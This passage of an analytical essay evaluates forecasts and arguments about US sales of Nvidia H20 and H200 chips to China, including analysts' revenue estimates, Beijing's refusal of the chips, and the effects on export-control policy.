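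His arithmetic on efficiency is weaker. Somala wrote that R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, and that if controls left China with 15 times less hardware, a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would still let it run twice as much inference as the United States. This assumes that only China has DeepSeek's efficiency, but DeepSeek had published its models, so American companies could run them too, on far more chips. Somala answered that Chinese developers could keep future breakthroughs to themselves. That is possible, but the advantage would then depend on American developers not finding similar methods.

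Beijing's choices also complicate Somala's case for banning the H20. When it made an exception for some H200s in 2026, it reserved them for training. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought officials wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. If Chinese chips were good enough for inference, as Somala partly argued, an H20 ban would have limited inference less than he hoped.

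### Errors of politics

The financial analysts' largest error was treating Washington's permission as the last obstacle to sales. On July 15, 2025, Bernstein estimated that Nvidia might capture $15 billion to $20 billion of additional revenue. It warned that a promise of licenses was not quite the same as having them, and that some customers might not get one. Both warnings were about what Washington would do, and neither allowed for Beijing discouraging its own companies from buying.

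Other forecasts relied on the same assumption. An analyst at William Blair, quoted by TipRanks, assumed Nvidia's China revenue would reach about $20 billion for the fiscal year, including $14.5 billion in the second half. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research thought nearly all of the $8 billion in lost quarterly sales could return as early as the last quarter.

Mark Lipasis of Evercore ISI started from the stock of unsold chips, according to Oninvest. If Nvidia had $2.75 billion of inventory, valued at cost, and normally earned a margin of 70 to 75 percent, then:

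**revenue = cost ÷ (1 − margin) = $2.75 billion ÷ 0.25 to 0.30 ≈ $9 billion to $11 billion**

At $12,000 a chip, this is 760,000 to 920,000 H20s, not far above the stock that Reuters' sources reported. Lipasis estimated reasonably what Nvidia could sell, but the forecast failed because so few customers bought the chips.

Atif Malik of Citi did better by advising investors to wait before putting China back into their financial models. Nvidia was also cautious, leaving H20s out of its official forecast even though Kress said on August 27 that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of them in the next quarter if geopolitical issues eased. Some problems were still on the American side. Officials expected the government to receive 15 percent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but had not published a rule to collect it.

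Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s that quarter, or roughly 4,000 chips. That was between 1 and 2.5 percent of what Kress had said was possible. Forecasters had reason to expect more in mid-July, when Beijing had no known limit on H20 purchases and Chinese companies seemed eager to buy. Nvidia, which had the best information, was ordering more chips itself, so it also expected large sales.

Lutnick may have helped prove them wrong. He told CNBC that the H20 was only America's "fourth best" chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software that runs on them. According to a Financial Times report summarized by OODA Loop, some of China's senior leaders found the remarks "insulting", and efforts to move companies away from American chips intensified. China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years,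 so Beijing might have discouraged the purchases anyway.

The case for selling the H20 also seemed inconsistent. Sacks called it a "deprecated chip", which suggests that China would gain little from it, but a chip that weak could hardly keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei. Defenders of the sales can reply that the H20 was poor for frontier training but good for running models, so it could win customers without helping China catch up at the frontier. That position is coherent if inference does little to improve frontier models, but Somala and the signers of the letter disputed that.

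Opponents exaggerated in the other direction. On July 18, the chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote to Lutnick that the H20 "significantly outperforms anything Chinese chipmakers like Huawei can currently produce". The claim is defensible for inference but not in general, because Huawei's Ascend 910C has a much higher specified arithmetic speed.

Fortune (2025) reported in August that Jensen Huang had long warned that US controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out. Nvidia did lose nearly all of its Chinese data center sales. But Beijing kept promoting Chinese chips after Washington reopened the market, which supports Hausenloy's reply that China would pursue its own chips whatever the United States did. Speakers on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* asked how addicted China would be willing to become. Chinese companies still wanted millions of Nvidia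 cards in October 2026, so many developers did depend on the technology, even though their government was trying to end that dependence.

McGuire misread Beijing too, though he had much more evidence. In December 2025, he called its refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, arguing that China was too short of computing power to have any other good reason to refuse it. If Beijing had been holding out for a better chip, it should have accepted the H200, which Washington had just approved when he wrote. Instead, eleven months later, hundreds of thousands of H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in, as CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) also reported.

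McGuire could reply that Beijing was now holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But by then that explanation would fit almost any refusal, and the harm to Chinese developers kept growing. He had also said it was possible, but far less likely, that Beijing did not fully appreciate how few chips China could make. It seems more likely than either explanation that officials knew about the shortage and accepted it to build up Chinese suppliers.

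The signers of the July letter were more accurate about Washington. They warned that reopening H20 sales might encourage Beijing to ask for more access. Lutnick had already said that the sales were part of negotiations over rare earth minerals, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025), and less than five months after the letter Trump approved the far more powerful H200. The signers correctly expected further loosening of export controls, but they had not shown that Chinese pressure would cause it. Huang's lobbying was also a factor, and there is no public record of Beijing demanding the H200.
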